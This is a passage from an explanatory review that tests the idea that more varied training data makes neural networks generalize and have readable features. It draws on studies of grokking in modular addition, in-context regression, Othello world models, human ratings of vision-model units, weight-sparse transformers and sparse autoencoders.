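Hilton and colleagues left open whether the diversity hypothesis holds for other kinds of model. The most exact evidence comes from networks that do arithmetic, because researchers can list every possible input and sometimes work out the whole algorithm. Larger models allow more realistic tests, but when the diversity of their training data changes, some other factor usually changes too.

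### An algorithm that appears late in training

In grokking, a network at first gets every training example right but does badly on new ones, and it generalizes only after much more training on the same examples.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked inside a network while this happened. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (so 100 and 50 make 37). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got every training pair right. It did badly on the other pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times, after which its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

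The researchers worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It treats numbers as positions on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles, as on a clock. It does this at several frequencies at once. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. The score for each possible answer c is then roughly a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would leave near-ties: at k = 42, an answer that is off by 35 scores 0.998, because 42 × 35 is one more than a multiple of 113. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one only about 1.5.

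Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's predictions clearly worse. Removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. Of the 512 units in the main hidden layer, 433 mostly followed a single frequency.

The CoinRun work lacks a comparison in which generalization improves while the data stay the same. This experiment comes close to one, because the training pairs never changed. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it built the algorithm, but its accuracy on new pairs didn't visibly improve. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. Networks trained without weight decay or some other regularization didn't grok.

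This supports the idea that readable features come with generalization. It also shows that varied data aren't sufficient, since a network trained on the same pairs could memorize or generalize, depending on regularization and the length of training. The order was different in CoinRun, where agents completed most unseen levels before raters could make sense of their features. In the arithmetic network, the general features existed thousands of passes before they improved test accuracy.

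But people can interpret these features only if they know what to look for. A feature that follows cos(2π × 42a/113) is strongest when a is 0, then 35 and 78, then 43 and 70. A rater shown those numbers as dataset examples would find no common theme. Nanda and colleagues found the pattern by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. The "if" half of the hypothesis can therefore look false until somebody finds the right mathematical description.

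The data don't fully determine the algorithm either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that networks learn different circuits for the same task when the training settings change. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the wave-like features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network with favorable starting weights come to dominate during training.

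### How much data the general solution needs

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason why the amount of data matters. With weight decay, training minimizes

error on the training data + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of the penalty. A network can keep reducing its error by giving the right answers higher scores, but this generally takes larger weights. Training therefore favours whichever mechanism gets high scores from small weights, a property that Varma and colleagues call efficiency.

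A memorizing mechanism has to store something for every additional example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A general algorithm stays equally efficient because it already handles the new examples. Above some critical amount of data, the general algorithm should therefore be the more efficient of the two.

The researchers tested both halves of this argument on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on random answers to get ones that only memorize. To get networks that only generalize, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric components. As expected, with more data, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, and the generalizing networks did not.

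They then predicted that a network could lose an algorithm it had already learned. To test this, they trained a network on all the pairs until it generalized, then continued training it on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the test pairs fell from 100% to almost zero. This happened at about the same subset size for every strength of weight decay tested. They also predicted that some networks trained on close to the critical number of pairs would end up with a mixture of the two mechanisms. Out of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly finished with middling test accuracy, including one that reached 83%.

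Varma and colleagues located the threshold by test accuracy and used the features mainly to identify generalizing networks, so their experiments show a loss of general behaviour more directly than a loss of readable features. They are stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of separately trained agents, because removing examples undid what a single network had learned. An equivalent CoinRun experiment would take an agent trained on 100,000 levels, continue training it on only 100 with weight decay, and repeat the buzzsaw editing test during that training.

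The threshold probably won't be as sharp in realistic tasks. Varma and colleagues point out that modular addition has two clusters of solutions with nothing in between, whereas realistic tasks involve many mechanisms that differ in efficiency. An agent might therefore learn general buzzsaw detectors from far fewer levels than it needs for general enemy detectors.

### More tasks or more practice on the same ones

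Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied diversity more directly in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They studied in-context learning, in which a model performs a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model saw up to 16 pairs of x and y, where x was a random list of eight numbers and y was w · x plus noise. At each point it had to predict the next y. They trained transformers on M different tasks and tested them on new ones.

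There are two ideal strategies to compare a model with. One treats the M training tasks as the only possibilities. It estimates w by averaging them, giving task i a weight proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

so that tasks that fit the examples count most. Here σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the best possible strategy for the training tasks, but a poor one for new tasks when M is small. The other strategy is ridge regression, which estimates

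w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the examples' x values in rows and y holds their answers. It requires no knowledge of the training tasks and is the best strategy when w could be anything.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the memorizing strategy. With more, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences per task made the model more like the memorizing strategy. Above it, more sequences made the model more like ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

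Raventós and colleagues compared the models' predictions and weights but did not examine their features, so the experiment does not show whether those features became readable. It does separate the effects of variety and repetition, which the CoinRun experiment could not do. More practice per task favoured memorization only when there were too few tasks.

Smaller transformers trained on too few tasks first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. If CoinRun agents behave similarly, an agent with 100 levels may have its clearest features partway through training.

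The results also count against the speculation that a larger model could do without diversity, at least at the sizes tested. The smaller transformer had a threshold of only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, and making the model wider or deeper raised it. Widening the standard-sized model did not change its threshold. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy.

### Reading a board from lists of moves

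Two datasets of Othello games let researchers compare the internals of models trained on narrow and varied data. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, without showing them a board.

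Li and colleagues trained one model on 80% of about 140,000 championship games, in which experts play strategically and so visit a limited range of positions. They trained the other on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. For each layer, they then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The linear probes could only take weighted sums of activations, while the nonlinear probes were small two-layer networks. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

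| Training data | Illegal moves predicted | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The board was much easier to recover from the model with varied training. Li and colleagues also altered activations so that a probe would read one square differently, and found that this could change the predicted moves to match the altered board. The predictions therefore depended partly on the board information.

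The hypothesis predicts this result, but the synthetic dataset was also almost 180 times larger. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven kinds of language model on equal numbers of championship and synthetic games. With 20,000 games, every model made fewer illegal predictions when trained on championship games. GPT-2's error rate was 17.7% with championship games and 26.8% with synthetic ones. With 2 million synthetic games its error rate was still 10.4%, compared with 5.6% for the full championship set. It fell below 0.1% only with the full synthetic dataset.

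Variety therefore gave no advantage when the models had trained on the same number of games. However, if each model's test games came from the same source as its training games, the comparison favours championship training, because expert play is more predictable. These figures also describe behaviour and do not measure how well probes could read the board at equal dataset sizes. Probing both types of model after the same number of training games would separate the effect of variety from that of dataset size.

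Li and colleagues tried reducing variety without reducing the number of games. They trained a model on 20 million synthetic games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The model still predicted illegal moves just 0.02% of the time. A large gap in the training data doesn't necessarily matter if a model can learn the same rules from the remaining data.

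The linear probes' failure depended on how the discs were labelled. Yuan and Søgaard recount that later researchers got error rates below 10% with linear probes by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. That work, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), used only the model trained on synthetic games, but perhaps the championship model also stores the board in a simpler form than Li and colleagues' probes suggested.

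Probes learn from thousands of labelled positions and can combine hundreds of activations, so a low error rate shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract. A human rater who inspected individual units might still not recognize squares and discs.

### People judging vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured readability with far more people than the two CoinRun raters. They compared nine image models, choosing 84 units at random from most of them, for a total of 767. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two further images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

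The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two pairs of models allow a comparison of training data. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer were trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs, while CLIP versions of both were trained on 400 million images from the web.

People were right about 80% of the time for every model when the reference images were real photographs. Few of the differences between models were statistically significant, and none of the newer models beat GoogLeNet. Units were no easier to understand in models that had more weights, were trained on more images, or classified ImageNet photographs more accurately, even though accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%.

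This result counts against a simple reading of the hypothesis, in which broader data always makes features more readable when it improves generalization. But the comparison isn't a clean test of diversity, because the CLIP models were also trained on a different objective, matching images with captions. Also, a dataset of 400 million images isn't necessarily 400 times as varied as one of 1 million.

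The comparison may also have started with too much data. In the CoinRun experiment, the average rating barely changed between 30,000 and 100,000 levels. If a million photographs are already past the point where ratings level off, more data would make no difference even if the hypothesis were true. A fairer test would include models trained on only a few thousand photographs, which are easy to memorize.

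Zimmermann and colleagues also tested only single units, so superposition could have hidden an improvement in features that are spread over many units.

The results do hint that the level of abstraction matters. In both CLIP models, units in later layers were much easier to interpret than those in earlier layers. This pattern was far weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on large datasets might make later layers more interpretable and early ones less so, a trade-off that an average over the whole network would hide. Web images and captions may vary most in their subject matter, which later layers usually represent, but nobody measured that variety separately.

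High scores also depended on extreme examples, which suggests that people mostly understood a unit's strongest responses. They did much worse when the two test images came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations and the corresponding point near the bottom, instead of the very top and bottom. With generated reference images, their success fell almost to chance. Adversarial training made one model's generated images more helpful, but real photographs were still better.

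The task would suit the CoinRun agents. People would predict what a unit does without judging whether that ought to matter in the game, which would separate the two criteria that Hilton and colleagues' raters had to combine. The 14 agents have 448 channels in total in layer 2b, fewer than the number of units in the vision study.

### Other reasons why features look clear or obscure

One feature can be much easier to find than another in a network that has learned both equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones to output two statistically independent features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly on new lists.

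To measure how strongly the network represented each feature, the researchers predicted its activations φ from the feature's value f and calculated

R² = 1 − (average of ‖Wf − φ‖²) / (average of ‖φ‖²)

where W is the best linear predictor and the activations have an average of zero. The easy feature explained far more of the activations than the hard one. Plotted along their two main directions of variation, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy feature and showed almost no sign of the hard one.

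This is partly because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Lampinen and colleagues report that a feature's frequency in the training data also affects how strongly a network represents it. These biases appeared across several kinds of network, though some combinations of network design and task reversed them.

More diverse training can therefore change which features stand out without changing which ones exist. A generator that moved the coin around would change how often the agent saw it in each setting, and perhaps when the agent learned to detect it. This problem especially affects methods that look for large activations. It should affect attribution less, since both features in Lampinen and colleagues' network mattered equally to its output.

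Researchers can also make a network easier to interpret by restricting it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. The researchers then cut each model down to the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still perform a simple task.

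One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this used two units in an early layer, one to detect any quotation mark and one to tell single from double. A later layer then copied the type of the opening mark. The circuit worked with the rest of the model removed, and the model failed at the task when the researchers deleted the circuit's few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits in these models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

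More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. For a model of a given size, forcing more weights to zero makes circuits simpler but predictions worse, although larger models improve this trade-off. The sparse models are also much smaller than leading models, and much of what they compute is still unexplained.

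The sparse models are easier to read because of the constraint on their weights, not because of more varied text, so diversity can't be the only thing that determines readability. This weakens the "if" half of the hypothesis, because ordinary models that predict text about as well have circuits that are much harder to isolate. It doesn't contradict the "only if" half, because the sparse models' training text was presumably diverse too. Hilton and colleagues also saw an effect of architecture when a shallower network gathered its object detectors into one layer.

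### Scoring features with sparse autoencoders

Automatic scoring might let researchers compare many more models than human raters could. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies language models that researchers have trained to have an odd habit, to see whether interpretability methods can find it. In one test, a sparse autoencoder supplies the features, and the score is the share of active features whose labels are relevant to the habit. The study concludes that interpretability depends strongly on how the researchers trained the habit into the model. However, it compares training methods rather than amounts of variety in the data. This kind of score also measures only whether a method can find one known habit, not whether a model's features are readable in general.

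Such scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Training autoencoders on more data doesn't necessarily solve this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the number of training activations and found that an autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well without learning reproducible features.

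Researchers could test the hypothesis in language models by training copies of a model on the same amount of text drawn from few or many sources. They would need to train several autoencoders on each copy and check whether scores differed more between copies than between autoencoders trained on the same copy.
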